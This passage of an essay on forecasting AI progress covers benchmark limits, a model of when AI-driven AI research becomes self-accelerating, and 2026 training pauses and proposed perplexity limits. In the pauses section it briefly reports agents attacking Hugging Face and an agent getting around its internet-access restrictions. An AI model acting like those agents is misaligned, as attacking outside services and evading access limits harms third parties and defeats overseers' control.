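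Even when a test is published in advance, developers can train for it once it becomes famous, and its designers still decide what to test. ARC-AGI-3 had to include only games that people could finish, so it left out harder kinds of exploration. A fairer record would give equal attention to tests where AI has made little progress, such as Epoch AI's board game, and to trials in which agents tried to start profitable businesses.

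### AI that speeds up AI research

The rate of progress could change if AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, computation or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI

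- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
- The effect of AI on research is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The effect of algorithms on AI is about 6.5. This means that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index.

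If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. With these values, that requires each extra point on the index to make research about 15 per cent more productive. The researchers estimated the actual effect from the 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

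At 9 per cent, one extra point leads to research that adds a little over half a point, so each round of feedback is weaker than the last. But this result depends heavily on uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the other values stay the same, the loop strength comes out as follows:

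| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Three of the four combinations fall short of 1, so the evidence narrowly favours the conclusion that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet. AI's effect on research has also probably been growing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

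Other projections depend heavily on their assumptions. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields, and growth became explosive within six years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and computation to a problem produces more and more repetition and waste.

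The shape of the curve may not show which of them is right. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without self-amplifying feedback. OpenAI, for example, says that automation accounted for only part of its steep pre-training gains in 2026. But Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring a surge of pre-training advances "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

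Faster AI research might not lead to better adaptive learning. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work that is easy to check, such as making existing algorithms run faster. They think it may be much less useful for finding breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. Using AI to speed up AI research could therefore raise scores in mathematics and programming very quickly while models' ability to learn improved slowly. But a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a more sample-efficient way to learn, and progress would then spread well beyond those fields.

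### Deliberate slowing

Developers can also choose to slow down, and they did so several times in 2026. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

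These pauses show that leading companies will stop training when they consider the danger serious enough, but they are barely visible in the trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises 14 points a year, so a two-week pause sets it back by about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. By early December, thezvi was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

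A lasting agreement could have a much larger effect. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Models could still improve under such a limit through better training after pre-training. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improve at about half the rate of the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a strict limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

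For the invented index that gains 14 points a year, halving the rate would reduce the expected three-year gain from 42 points to 21. The 21-point shortfall is about twice the typical error of the original forecast. A political decision could therefore matter more than the ordinary variation that Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for.

A decision to slow AI development looks more likely than it did a year earlier, but no binding limit exists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a second essay calling for legislation to pace AI development. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors.

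### Stating the assumptions

Forecasters should state what they assume about both research feedback and deliberate slowing. Whitfill and colleagues do this for feedback by saying that their model doesn't apply if AI can speed up research without more computation. They also published a tool that lets people enter their own projection for computation, so someone who expects a data-centre shortage or a limit on training can see how that would change the forecast.

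Without such statements, we can learn little from whether a forecast came true. Suppose a forecaster extends the invented index and predicts a gain of 42 points in three years. During that time, AI doubles the speed of research and an international agreement cuts it in half. The index gains 42 points, so the forecast looks correct, although the forecaster foresaw neither change. If the agreement then collapsed, the same method would predict another 42 points over the next three years, but research at double speed would imply a gain of 84.
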